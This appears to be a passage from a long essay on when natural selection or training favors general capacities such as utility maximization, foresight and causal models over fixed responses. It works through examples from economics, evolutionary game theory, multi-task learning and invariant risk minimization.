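An animal that copes with every gamble must act as if it were maximizing one particular quantity, which seems to be just what the reply from breadth needs. But this holds only for the range of gambles on which selection has tested the animal. If those gambles yielded at most 25 units, its choices would have to fit the curve up to 25, and nothing would constrain them beyond that. The odds can be completely new, but the effect of food on offspring has to stay the same. In a place where a second helping is poisonous, the animal would still look for the lever that yields the most food, even though the extra food would poison it.

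### What evolution leaves to the individual

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm (the "principal" in economics) who hires a manager (the "agent"). The manager knows more about the day-to-day running of the firm, so the owner leaves many decisions to the manager and tries to set the right incentives. In this analogy, evolution "knows" whatever has stayed the same for long enough to affect which individuals survived, though it has no actual plans or beliefs. The individual, like the manager, knows about current local conditions.

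In their foraging model, an individual divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. Every combination of food and location has its own chance of success. The individual's rate of reproduction depends on how much of each food it gets. If the chances stay the same for long enough, selection can settle everything in advance, including where to look and for how long, and the individual can be an automaton. If they change too fast for that, the individual does best with a utility function that matches each food's effect on its rate of reproduction, and works out the rest from what it sees.

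Suppose an individual's rate of offspring is the square root of the berries it finds plus the square root of the mushrooms. The chance of finding berries is 0.6 in the meadow and 0.2 in the wood, and the chance of finding mushrooms is 0.1 in the meadow and 0.3 in the wood. The best plan is to spend two-thirds of the time looking for berries in the meadow and one-third looking for mushrooms in the wood, which gives a rate of 0.95. If the chances of finding berries in the two places then swap, an automaton that keeps to the old plan drops to 0.68, while an individual that chooses by utility looks for berries in the wood and stays at 0.95.

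An organism could have a separate fixed plan for each set of conditions, but the list of plans would soon become unmanageable. With three foods, four locations and five possible levels for the chance of success with each food in each location, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, sets of conditions.

Evolution doesn't leave individuals with only a desire for offspring, to learn for themselves what food is good for, because no individual has enough offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these probabilities, for an average of 4/3. An individual that doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 4/9, so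 the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

An individual with a built-in preference for A chooses it every time. That preference was shaped by the experience of thousands of ancestors, whereas the experimenter has only its own experience to go on. Not counting offspring from the trials, the individual with the preference averages 5/3 offspring, compared with 14/9 for the experimenter. If the two types start out equally common, the type with the built-in preference is about four times as common after 20 generations.

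In the same example, if conditions change so that B becomes the better option, the individual with the built-in preference chooses the worse one every time and averages 4/3, while the experimenter still averages 14/9. The division of labor that helps an animal find food in a strange place also leads it to pursue food there instead of offspring, which makes food a proxy goal.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give a more formal version of the argument. Selection shapes the utility function using facts that stay constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, and the individual adds local information, such as the position and strength of its prey. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a utility function can combine the two so that the individual makes the best choice given all the information. But in their model, an automaton with the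 right action stored for every possible signal would do equally well. The proof therefore shows that delegating choices to the individual can work, but not that it is better than storing responses. For that, Rayo and Robson rely on an argument they call speculative, that an animal that makes inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of actions.

### Specialized modules and rules of thumb

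Vromen's main objection to Robson is that the choice between a table of fixed responses and a general capacity leaves out everything in between. In Robson's account, *Evolution and Human Nature* (2002), evolution fixes an individual's preferences but leaves its beliefs open to local knowledge and its final choices flexible. This individual's rival is a simple automaton, and Vromen says there is no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such creatures.

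Evolutionary psychologists propose instead that the mind contains many specialized modules, each of which evolved for a recurring problem, such as finding a mate or avoiding predators, and switches on when its own kind of input appears. For example, people often make mistakes with a simple rule of logic but do much better when the same puzzle is about catching someone cheating on a deal. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues similarly emphasize "fast and frugal heuristics", rules of thumb that use very little information and work well in the right surroundings. A creature with enough modules or heuristics can be quite flexible without a general capacity.

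Suppose we add modules to the earlier arithmetic. Situations come in families of ten, and each module covers one family, scores 0.95 there and subtracts 0.08 from the total. With 30 situations, the survivor needs three modules, for a net score of 0.71, compared with 0.4 for both the table and the general rule. Modules stay ahead up to six families, but at seven their net score drops to 0.39, just below the general rule's. The general rule therefore breaks even at about 70 situations instead of 30. The number of families matters more than the number of situations. If there were only three families, selection would not favor the general rule no matter how many new situations turned up within them.

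A very crude heuristic can also do well. Vromen doubts that our distant ancestors could have kept a running total for Robson's slot machine, and suggests a rule that needs no memory: pull the same lever again if the last result was satisfactory, and otherwise switch. Suppose one lever succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. An individual using this rule spends three-quarters of its time on the better lever and succeeds 70 percent of the time. As Vromen points out, it never settles on one lever, but it still achieves seven-eighths of the success rate it would get by always pulling the better one. Selection would favor keeping a running total only if the benefit of gaining the last eighth outweighed the burden of the extra brain capacity.

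Vromen also disputes Robson's assumption that an automaton needs a separate instruction for every pair of bundles. A heuristic such as "take the ripest fruit in reach" handles any number of pairs. This seems right, and it means the automaton in Robson's example doesn't need a fast-growing list of instructions. The objection has less force against the break-even example, which counts situations rather than pairs, but that example still assumes that every situation needs its own entry.

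The cost of a general capacity is not really fixed, either. Vromen separates the costs of encoding it in the genes, growing the brain it needs, and thinking each time the individual uses it. Robson's comparison leaves out the last, and deliberation also brings a risk of mistakes. But the cost of thinking depends on how many choices an individual makes, not on how many kinds of situation it meets. If thinking costs the general rule another 0.1, the rule earns 0.3 and breaks even with the table at 35 situations instead of 30, so enough variety still favors it. If thinking costs another 0.4 or more, the general rule earns nothing, however varied the environment.

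Robson and the evolutionary psychologists agree that specialized devices may fail in new conditions, and Vromen accepts that a general capacity's benefits could outweigh its drawbacks if there were massive novelty. They disagree largely about how often our ancestors met new problems. Robson thinks that they kept meeting new ones, while the evolutionary psychologists think that they mostly met the same ones again and again. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, people can look like good maximizers across a wide range of familiar problems and still do badly on an unfamiliar one, because their performance doesn't come from a general capacity.

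### When the costs add up

One possible reason is that fixed responses, though simple individually, add up to a lot of complexity when an individual needs many of them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton develop this argument for two-player games in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. The paper, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is mainly about why altruism and spite evolve, but it also compares fixed responses with a general method.

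In the game they use, each player picks a number. A player's payoff is

own number × (*κ* × other's number + 1 − own number),

so a high number helps the other player if *κ* is positive and hurts the other player if *κ* is negative. Some players always pick the same number in a given game. Others, whom the paper calls rational, work out their best response each time. They maximize their own payoff plus *α* times the other player's, where a positive *α* means altruism and a negative *α* means spite.

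When there is only one game, a player with a fixed response can always play the equilibrium number, from which neither player could gain by departing alone. A rational player can't do better against it, so if being rational has any disadvantage, players with fixed responses take over.

A fixed player facing several games may need several numbers, because the equilibrium number is about 0.67 when *κ* is 0.5 and 0.4 when *κ* is −0.5. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize players by *ε*ₚ for each distinct number they store. Rational players incur this penalty only once, for their *α*, plus a penalty of *ε*ᵣ for being rational. The researchers then simulated populations of ten players over 30 rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to whatever would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population.

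With *ε*ᵣ set at 0.00001, rational players took over in every mix of these two games tested once the penalty *ε*ₚ reached 0.0015. At lower penalties, the population often went back and forth between the two types. Fixed players could still win at a higher penalty if the games were nearly identical, because one number then worked for both, or if one of the games came up only once in 20,000 times. Rational players needed the highest penalty when the two games were about equally common, because a separate number for each game is most useful then.

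So the penalty for a stored number had to be about 150 times the penalty for being rational. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They suggest that developing a capacity to reason carries a negligible one-off penalty, while learning each heuristic and recognizing when to use it carries a real one. Vromen would say nearly the opposite, that heuristics take little effort to use and deliberation takes a lot. The simulations can't settle this, because the penalties were built in as assumptions.

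Two games are a hard test for the general method, though, because it can save at most one stored number. With 30 games that each need a different number, it would save 29. If using one *α* for every game still gave up the same payoff, *ε*ₚ would need to be only about 0.00005, or five times *ε*ᵣ. That value is much more plausible, and it suggests that the argument from storing fewer numbers gets stronger as the variety grows, provided that one method suits all the games.

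The rational players that won often weren't maximizing their own payoff, even though selection had scored them on it. They also cared about the other player's payoff, because being known to care changed how other rational players treated them. Their *α* also depended on the mix of games. In a third game with a new *κ*, they could still work out a number, though with an *α* that suited the first two games, while the fixed players would have no number stored for it.

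## How much novelty does it take for selection to favor foresight?

In the break-even arithmetic, the table of fixed responses was always right and did worse than a general capacity only when its entries took too many resources to store. But a survivor can't have an entry for a situation that neither it nor its ancestors have met. If new situations arrive quickly enough, most of the entries will be missing, and selection can favor a general capacity even if storing entries takes no resources. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, work out how quickly new situations must arrive in a game where it helps to foresee another player's choices. Their model extends Robson's argument about unknown gambles to situations where another player's tastes are unknown.

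### Hosts and guests

Suppose a host picks one of two menus, each with two dishes. A guest then picks a dish from that menu, and both eat it. All hosts have the same tastes, and so do all guests, but the hosts don't know what the guests like. There are a great many of each, and they pair off at random every time, so no guest gains by hiding a preference to influence later hosts. The four dishes are random draws from a pool. At the start of each period, one new dish joins the pool and stays there.

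In the general model, the game is a fixed tree with any number of stages. A different role moves at each stage, every mover has the same number of actions, *A*, and every path through the tree ends in an outcome from the pool. Each outcome gives each role a fixed payoff. After each play, the strategy that earned the highest payoff in a role becomes more common in that role. All players can see which outcomes were available in past plays and what players chose.

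Naive hosts treat every pair of menus as a separate situation. In the model, they can play a pair they have met before as well as possible, but in a new pair they follow a fixed rule that depends only on their own payoffs. Suppose lamb is worth 8 to a host, soup 4, curry 3 and trout 1. One menu offers lamb and trout, and the other offers soup and curry. A sensible naive rule is to pick the menu with the higher average payoff, which here is lamb and trout, at 4.5 against 3.5. But if guests prefer trout to lamb, they choose trout and the host gets 1, when the other menu would have given at least 3.

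Sophisticated hosts keep track of what guests choose from each pair of dishes. Suppose a host once saw guests take trout over lamb, and on another day saw them take curry over soup. The host then knows that the first menu will lead to trout and the second to curry. A host who prefers curry to trout picks the second menu, even though the two menus have never appeared together before. This strategy, foresight, means working back from the last move, assuming that everyone after you will choose what is best for them, and choosing accordingly. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium. The model also includes sophisticated players who learn other people's tastes but use the knowledge badly.

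If hosts' and guests' tastes are unrelated, the best naive rule picks the right menu in three-quarters of new games, while a host with foresight who knows the guests' tastes picks it in all of them. The naive rule's figure is an average over three equally common kinds of game, (1 + 3/4 + 1/2) ÷ 3. In the first kind, the host likes both dishes on one menu better than both on the other, and the model assumes that every host gets these games right. In the second, the host's favorite shares a menu with the third favorite, and Robalino and Robson calculate that this menu is right three-quarters of the time. In the third, the favorite shares a menu with the least favorite, and each menu is right half the time.

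The theorem requires only that sophisticated players behave as if they had learned the others' tastes, so the hosts need not think about their guests' minds. Robalino and Robson give the example of vervet monkeys, which sometimes make the alarm call for a leopard when their group is losing a fight, and everyone scatters. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident during a losing fight and repeated it because it worked.

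### Too fast, too slow and in between

In the model, novelty is measured by how many times people play before the next outcome arrives. When the pool holds *m* outcomes, they play about *m*^α times, so a lower α means that new outcomes arrive after fewer plays.

The main theorem says that if

1 < α < *A*² − 1,

then the share of players using foresight tends to 1 in every role except the last to move, where nobody needs foresight because nobody moves afterward. With two menus of two dishes, *A* is 2, so α has to lie between 1 and 3.

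The lower bound comes from counting pairs. A pool of *m* dishes contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and a new dish adds one pair for every dish already there. Sophisticated hosts can keep up with the new pairs only if the number of plays per period grows faster than the number of new pairs, so α must be above 1. Proving that they do keep up is harder, because random draws also repeat pairs that the hosts already know.

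The upper bound comes from counting games. A naive host's situation is a way of filling four places from *m* dishes, so there are *m*⁴ possible situations. There have been at most *m* periods so far, with at most *m*^α plays in each, or *m*^(α+1) plays altogether. The share of situations that naive hosts have met is therefore at most

*m*^(α+1) ÷ *m*⁴ = *m*^(α−3),

which shrinks toward zero if α is below 3. The naive hosts meet more and more games but fall further and further behind.

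A pool of 100 dishes contains 4,950 pairs, 99 of which came with the newest dish, and there are 100 million possible games.

| α | Plays this period | Plays so far, at most | Who can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | Nobody |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million | Sophisticated hosts only |
| 4 | 100 million | 10 billion | Both |

When α is 2, hosts have 10,000 plays in which to learn about 99 new pairs. If they choose one of the two menus in each play, roughly at random, each pair comes up about twice per period. About 14 percent of the new pairs go unseen in their first period, and about 2 percent are still unseen after the second. The sophisticated hosts therefore lack knowledge mainly about the latest dishes, which appear in only a few percent of games. The naive hosts have met at most one game in a hundred.

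When α is 0.5, there are ten plays for the 99 new pairs. Even if every play so far had revealed two new pairs, one from each menu, the sophisticated hosts would know at most 2,000 of the 4,950 pairs, or about 40 percent. Once there are 10,000 dishes, they would know at most 4 percent. Both types are then mostly guessing, and the sophisticated hosts win only if their default guess happens to be better than the naive hosts' guess.

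When α is 4, each possible game comes up about once per period, so naive hosts have met nearly all of them, except some with the newest dishes. If they play well the second time they meet a game, they may do as well as the hosts with foresight. The theorem doesn't determine who wins here, because it doesn't cover how naive players behave in familiar games.

More novelty is therefore not always better for the reply from breadth. New situations have to arrive too fast for a table of fixed responses to keep up, but slowly enough for the general capacity to do so. In this model, with three actions at each node, both conditions hold for any α between 1 and 8. The range is wider for players who move earlier. Suppose that somebody picks one of two cafés before the host picks a menu there. That person faces eight possible dishes, so a naive player in that role falls behind whenever α is below 7.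 A sophisticated player still needs only an α above 1. It has to learn the guests' tastes before the hosts', since a host who picks a menu is choosing the dish that the guest will take from it, but the number of pairs to learn for each role is the same as before.

### When foresight costs something

The theorem still holds if sophisticated players lose a small enough fixed amount of payoff in every game. Suppose that picking the wrong menu loses a host 2 units on average. The best naive rule is wrong in a quarter of new games, so it loses an average of 0.5 units per game, and foresight is worth having if it reduces payoff by less than that. Outside the theorem's range of α, even a small reduction could give naive players the advantage.

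The constant arrival of new games reverses an earlier result. As Robson and Robalino recount in their survey, Dale Stahl showed in 1993 that players who don't reason at all, but happen to have the right strategy, can survive alongside smarter ones, and can sometimes drive them out if being smart carries a fitness penalty. In Stahl's model, the strategic environment stays the same, so a strategy that happens to be right remains right. When new games keep arriving, a naive rule would have to happen to be right in each of them, and any rule fixed in advance will, with probability one, go wrong in some positive fraction of them.

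Robalino and Robson add that accounting for the resources memory uses might favor foresight even more. In the example with 100 dishes and α at 2, a sophisticated host has 4,950 pairs to remember, while a naive host has up to a million games. But the theorem is about who can learn in time, and it would hold even if memory used no resources. It therefore gives a reason to favor general capacities that doesn't depend on how many resources storing and thinking use, which is disputed.

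### Novelty or complexity?

Robalino and Robson argue that foresight wins in this model because new outcomes keep arriving, not because the pool grows forever and makes the world too complicated for naive players. They sketch a version in which the pool stays the same size because a random old outcome disappears whenever a new one arrives. There should again be a range of arrival rates at which naive players mostly face new games while sophisticated players often know the tastes they need.

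We can estimate this range for a pool of 100 dishes. If one dish is replaced each period, a given pair lasts about 50 periods before one of its dishes is replaced, and a given set of four lasts about 25. A pair comes up once on average during its lifetime if there are about 100 plays per period. A particular game comes up once if there are about 4 million. So between roughly 100 and 4 million plays per period, hosts usually see what guests would choose from a pair, but seldom see the same game twice.

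If no dishes were replaced, the world would be just as complex, with the same 100 million games, but naive hosts would eventually meet them all, though the complexity would delay this. New dishes can keep them permanently behind. A long record of selection in a complex but unchanging environment is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than the environment's complexity suggests.

### Do people learn this way?

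In *Applying theory of mind*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) tested whether people learn others' preferences and use that knowledge in new games. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

They first worked out how many examples different kinds of learner need to reach a given level of reliability when the pool is fixed at *N* outcomes. The number grows in proportion to *N*⁴ for a naive learner, *N*² for one who learns preferences pair by pair, and *N* for one who also assumes that the preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers trout to lamb and lamb to soup must prefer trout to soup. Doubling the pool multiplies the examples needed by 16, 4 and 2 respectively.

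In the experiment, 174 students at Simon Fraser University played in 20 sessions. Half always moved first and half second, in games like the one with the menus. There were seven outcomes, enough for 105 strategically different games, and each session lasted 90 rounds with random, anonymous pairing. Players saw their own payoffs in money but only question marks for the other person's. They learned from the instructions that each amount they saw was always paired with one particular amount for the other person. After each round, they saw what their partner did and how many pairs ended up at each outcome.

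Kimbrough and colleagues made the games harder in stages. After round 15, they removed games in which one option was better for the first mover whatever the second mover did. After round 30, they also removed games in which choosing the option with the higher average gave the right answer. First movers chose correctly 92 percent of the time when one option was clearly better, and 84 percent when the option with the higher average was correct. In the last 60 rounds, they were right 48 percent of the time when the option with the higher average was wrong, and 69 percent when the averages tied. First movers' choices improved over the session.

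To see where the improvement came from, the researchers compared these choices with choices in new games whose answer the player couldn't have inferred from past partners.

| What the first mover could draw on | Gain in chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| The same game had come up before | 5 percentage points |
| A new game, with the answer implied by past partners' choices | 9 points |
| A new game, with the answer implied only if preferences are consistent | 4.5 points (weak evidence) |

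The gain of 9 points is good evidence that people carry knowledge of others' preferences into new games, which a purely naive learner could not do. But it is far smaller than the gain in the model, where a sophisticated player with the same information is right every time. People mostly ignored what they could have learned from other pairs. When Kimbrough and colleagues used choices from the whole session instead of those of the player's own partners, all three effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Second movers made some of the learning harder by failing to pick the better outcome for themselves about 14 percent of the time.

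The students were also poor at naive learning. Because the last 60 rounds of each session used only 17 to 27 different games, many games came up several times. In the theory, naive players always get a game right after seeing it once, but having seen a game before gave the students just 5 points. This suggests that the theory is generous to naive players, as its designers intended, and that real creatures who learn case by case might fall behind at slower rates of novelty than the theorem requires.

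Participants also filled in a questionnaire on autistic traits. When the answer followed only from consistent preferences, people with few such traits gained 13 points, while those with many lost 6, a loss that could be due to chance. Kimbrough and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill in their games is part of theory of mind. But people with few autistic traits also gained more from having met the same game before (12 points, compared with 1 for those with many), and remembering a game requires no insight into other people. The scores may partly reflect something broader, such as how closely people attended to earlier rounds.

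We can't learn from the experiment what selected for this ability, because the students already had it. Robalino and Robson suggest that a rise in novelty, such as our ancestors' move from the trees to the savannah, could have led selection to favor strategic intelligence. Their suggestion fits the theorem, but testing it would require estimating how often new outcomes appeared relative to how often our ancestors interacted with each other.

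### How far the result reaches

In this model, nearly all the novelty that foresight handles comes from new combinations of familiar outcomes. A sophisticated host doesn't know how guests rank a new dish until they have chosen it or turned it down. The theorem holds because games with unfamiliar dishes become rare as the pool grows. Hosts also know immediately what a new dish is worth to them, though neither they nor their ancestors have tasted it. An animal that had to discover which new foods were poisonous would have a harder time.

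Foresight also has to be among the candidates from the start. The theorem assumes that some players in every role already use it, and that the sophisticated players can rely on this when they interpret others' choices. Selection then makes foresight common, but the model doesn't explain how it arose.

The players also always know the rules of the game. Robalino and Robson say that choosing the game tree at random each time wouldn't fundamentally change the result, so the rules needn't stay the same. But a host who didn't know that the guest would choose next could not work back from the guest's choice. Robalino and Robson also say that evolution could not deal with completely unrestricted novelty.

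The guests' tastes never change either, and a change could temporarily make foresight a disadvantage. If all the guests' preferences suddenly reversed, a host who relied on the old ones would choose correctly in only half of new games, compared with three-quarters for a naive host who took the higher average. With 100 dishes and α at 2, about 86 percent of pairs would come up again within one period, so a host who trusted only the latest choice from each pair would recover quickly. One who treated a preference as settled after seeing it once would keep making the same mistakes. Robalino and Robson expect that sophisticated strategies could be extended to handle occasional shifts in taste, and that this would give them a further advantage, but they don't model it. In a history without such shifts, selection would not have favored the host who kept checking.

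## How many environments does learning theory ask for?

Learning theory is the mathematics of when success on past examples carries over to new ones. It deals more directly with how many environments a survivor needs to have been through than Robalino and Robson's theorem, which is about how fast new situations arrive. The number depends on how the new environment differs from the old ones. If it is another draw from the same source, we can calculate a number, though it may be large. If misleading cues can change, the number depends on how many such cues there are. If causes can change, the theorems describe what a successful survivor must know, but not how many environments it would need to learn it.

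### Another draw from the same source

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) considers a learner that faces related tasks, all drawn at random from one fixed source. A task could be recognizing one person's face or, for the delivery robot, working in one town. The learer gets *n* tasks and a number of examples of each. A different answer may suit each task, so the learner looks for a set of possible answers that contains a good one for every task and is small enough to search with few examples. For the robot, the set might contain every braking rule based on grip and slope, with the exact numbers left open. In a new town, the robot would only need to fit the numbers, so a well-chosen set works as a general capacity.

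Baxter proved that the learner can rely on its training results, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has enough examples of each task and the number of tasks is at least

*n* = (256 ÷ ε²) × ln(8*C* ÷ δ).

*C* is roughly the number of noticeably different sets that the learner could have chosen. The results are reliable if the average error on new tasks, using the best answer in the chosen set, exceeds the average error on the training tasks by at most ε.

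Suppose that error runs from 0 to 1, we want ε to be 0.1, and we want to be 95 percent sure. The formula gives about 307,000 towns for 1,000 possible sets and about 484,000 for a million. The increase is fairly small because *C* appears only inside a logarithm, but halving ε at least quadruples the number of environments.

These numbers are enough but may be far more than necessary. If the company had 1,000 candidates and could measure each one's error perfectly in every town, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would reduce 307,000 to about 530. We can learn more from how the number grows than from its size.

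Baxter also applied the theorem to neural networks that have one part shared by all tasks and a small separate part for each task. The shared part turns raw input into *k* useful features. If it has *W* adjustable weights, the number of tasks that suffices grows in proportion to *W*, and the number of examples per task grows like *k* + *W*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, a network needs about 10,010 examples to learn a single task. If it learns 1,000 tasks together, it needs about 20 examples of each, and a new task then takes about 10. Baxter also recounts an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

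The guarantee covers only the average over new tasks, so a few could still go very badly. If the average error on new towns is 0.02, an error of 0.5 or more can occur in at most 4 percent of them, since otherwise the average would be higher. Baxter also points out that someone has to supply the candidate sets. If none of them contains good answers to most tasks, the learner's results will show that it does badly, but more tasks won't improve them.

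### Kinds of environment that never came up

A product can perform disastrously in a kind of environment that makes up one in a thousand without affecting its average performance much, and the training sample may not include that kind at all. If a kind has frequency *f*, the chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 0.001, that chance is 0.37 for 1,000 environments and 0.05 for 3,000.

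Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of town and 1,000 flawed methods. Each method fails in only one kind of town, and no two fail in the same kind. Selection is as strict as possible and drops a method the first time it fails.

| Towns sampled | Chance of missing a given kind | Flawed methods left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 368 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

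About 3,000 towns are enough to be 95 percent sure of catching one particular flaw, but catching them all with the same confidence takes about 9,900. A survivor with a perfect record in 3,000 towns could easily be one of the 50 flawed ones.

Real selection is seldom this strict. If good methods also fail occasionally through bad luck, one extra failure in 3,000 towns is hard to notice. Baxter shows that the required number of environments grows like 1/ε, instead of 1/ε², if the learner makes no errors in training. When ε is 0.001, these factors are a thousand and a million, respectively.

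The draws also have to be independent. Suppose one region in a thousand has streets that flood, and the company picks 10 regions at random and trains in 100 towns in each. It has trained in 1,000 towns but made only 10 draws for flooding, so there is a 99 percent chance that none of its regions floods. Similarly, thirty years of cheap oil gave firms many chances to learn about customers and wages, but arguably only one draw of the oil market.

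### Cues that work only in some places

So far the new environment has come from the same source as the old ones. If it doesn't, a cue that was reliable in training may become unreliable or even reverse. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the program can do well in training by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

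Differences between sets of photographs might help, even though more photographs of the same kind wouldn't. If 80 percent of the cows in one country are on grass and 90 percent in another, the link between cows and grass varies, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore want to give the learner a label for the environment each example came from. Shuffling all the examples together, as programmers usually do, destroys this information.

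They illustrate the idea with a quantity that has one cause and one effect. For the robot, we can think of overnight cold causing ice, and ice making the street pale. In their equations, ice equals cold plus noise with variance *v*, and paleness equals ice plus noise with variance 1. The variance of cold is also *v*. The best prediction of ice from both is then

(cold + *v* × paleness) ÷ (*v* + 1).

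This puts weights of 0.09 on cold and 0.91 on paleness when *v* is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when *v* is 20. The best prediction from cold alone puts a weight of 1 on cold in both environments. It's less accurate, but it still works if somebody paints the street white.

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, tries to find predictions of the second sort. The learner looks for features of its input such that a single prediction rule based on them is the best possible rule in every training environment at once. Among the features that pass this test, it picks those with the lowest total error. In symbols, it chooses features Φ and a rule *w* to minimize

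Σ (error of *w* applied to Φ in environment *e*),

on the condition that no other rule applied to Φ would have a lower error in any training environment *e*.

Ordinary selection has no such condition. It depends on average performance, so it would favor a robot that relied on paleness as long as that helped on average. Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test where this goes wrong, using images of handwritten digits in red or green. A program must classify each digit as low or high. Going by shape is right 75 percent of the time, because they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images. Going by color is right 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. A learner that minimizes its average training error will rely on color, and training it longer on the same images wouldn't change that.

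How many environments does IRM need? For linear problems, where features and predictions are weighted sums, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a rule which is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all related ones if there are more than

*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

training environments. Here *d* is the number of input measurements and *r* is the number of independent features that the learner keeps. With 100 measurements and 10 features, this means more than 100 environments. They must also differ enough from each other. Two random halves of the same data don't count as two environments.

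*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a simpler condition for a model in which the learner must distinguish two classes. Some features relate to the class in the same way in every environment, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently in different environments. The paper assumes unlimited examples from each environment to isolate the effect of the number of environments. IRM then produces the predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

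To see why, suppose the robot has two unreliable cues for ice, the paleness of the ground and the number of people in thick coats. The table gives the average reading of each cue on icy streets. On clear streets the averages have the opposite sign, and the noise is the same everywhere.

| Town | Paleness | Coats | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With only towns 1 and 2, IRM would reject either cue alone because each varies in strength. But their sum is equally informative in both towns, so it passes IRM's test, and using it lowers the training error. In town 3, the sum points to the wrong answer. Two cues therefore require a third training town, which solves the problem because no weighted combination of the cues has the same average in all three towns unless both weights are zero.

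By this count, the second robot's 12 towns could rule out at most 11 misleading cues, but a camera image could easily contain hundreds. Unlike the coverage sum, this condition depends on how many ways there are to be misled, not on how common each kind of town is. A thousand towns with the same averages as town 1 would count as only one town.

Without the assumption of linearity, the result is much worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features when its input looks like the training environments, and all features otherwise. With 100 environmental features and one choice of their settings, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training inputs. This difference would barely affect IRM's usual penalty. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor relies on the misleading features almost every time.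 If their relationship to the class has reversed strongly enough, it is wrong in more than about 97 percent of cases.

This proves that such a predictor exists and would score well, but not that training would produce it. Arjovsky and colleagues had been unable to prove a guarantee for the nonlinear case, though they report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the simplified version of IRM used in practice can miss the invariance even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

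Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the failure would not occur if the training environments covered nearly the whole space of possible environments. But in that case ordinary training should do just as well. Domain randomization also relies on such broad coverage.

### Changes in causes

Decision theorists use regret to measure how far a survivor falls short of a maximizer. Regret is the expected payoff of the best available policy minus that of the policy used. When the unit cost jumped to 80, the list firms' regret was 100 − (−300) = 400, and the formula firms' was zero. When demand grew, the formula firms' regret was 6,400 − 3,900 = 2,500.

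Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, found that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of what influences what and how strongly. The model is implicit in how the agent's choices change when the environment does, and an observer can work it out from those choices even if nothing inside the agent looks like a diagram of causes.

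Suppose the robot can't see ice and has to choose between driving fast and driving slowly. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a clear street and 0 on an icy one, while driving slowly always earns 0.6. Streets are normally icy with probability *p*. The operator now tells the robot that there is a probability *q* that somebody has flooded the street, in which case it is certain to have frozen. The expected reward from driving fast is then (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), and a robot with no regret switches to driving slowly when this falls to 0.6. An observer who sees it switch at *q* = 0.25 can therefore infer that streets are normally icy with probability *p* = 0.2.

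If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.03, the robot might switch at any *q* from about 0.21 to 0.29, so the observer's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24. Halving the permitted regret to 0.015 narrows the range of estimates to 0.18 to 0.22. In the general theorem, too, the error in the recovered model is zero when regret is zero and grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Weak causal links may be impossible to detect if there is any regret.

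The same method reveals the direction of causes. The robot should slow down if it's told that a pipe has burst on a freezing night, but not if it's told that the council has painted a street white, because paint doesn't cause ice. To respond well to both reports, the robot must distinguish a cause of ice from something that merely accompanies it.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent knows what has changed. (Coping with unknown changes is at least as hard, so it can't require less knowledge.) The agent must also have low regret under every "local intervention", which sets or transforms one feature without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of these. Then, except in some finely balanced cases, its policies are enough to identify the causal relations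 among all the features that influence its payoff.

This is a very large set of changes. A yes-or-no feature allows four local interventions: leave it alone, force it to yes, force it to no, or reverse it. Ten such features allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

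They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these changes, for any payoff that depends on the features in the model. So a survivor that has learned such a model could, in principle, also handle new causes of trouble and new goals.

A survivor of selection isn't guaranteed to behave well after a change if its history fits two causal explanations that call for different behavior after that change. For example, if pale streets and icy streets always go together, no record of the two, however long, shows whether one causes the other. The history has to include cases that separate them, such as a street painted white in July, which is pale but not icy. Otherwise, the answer has to come from the designer or from earlier selection.

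### Many goals in one environment

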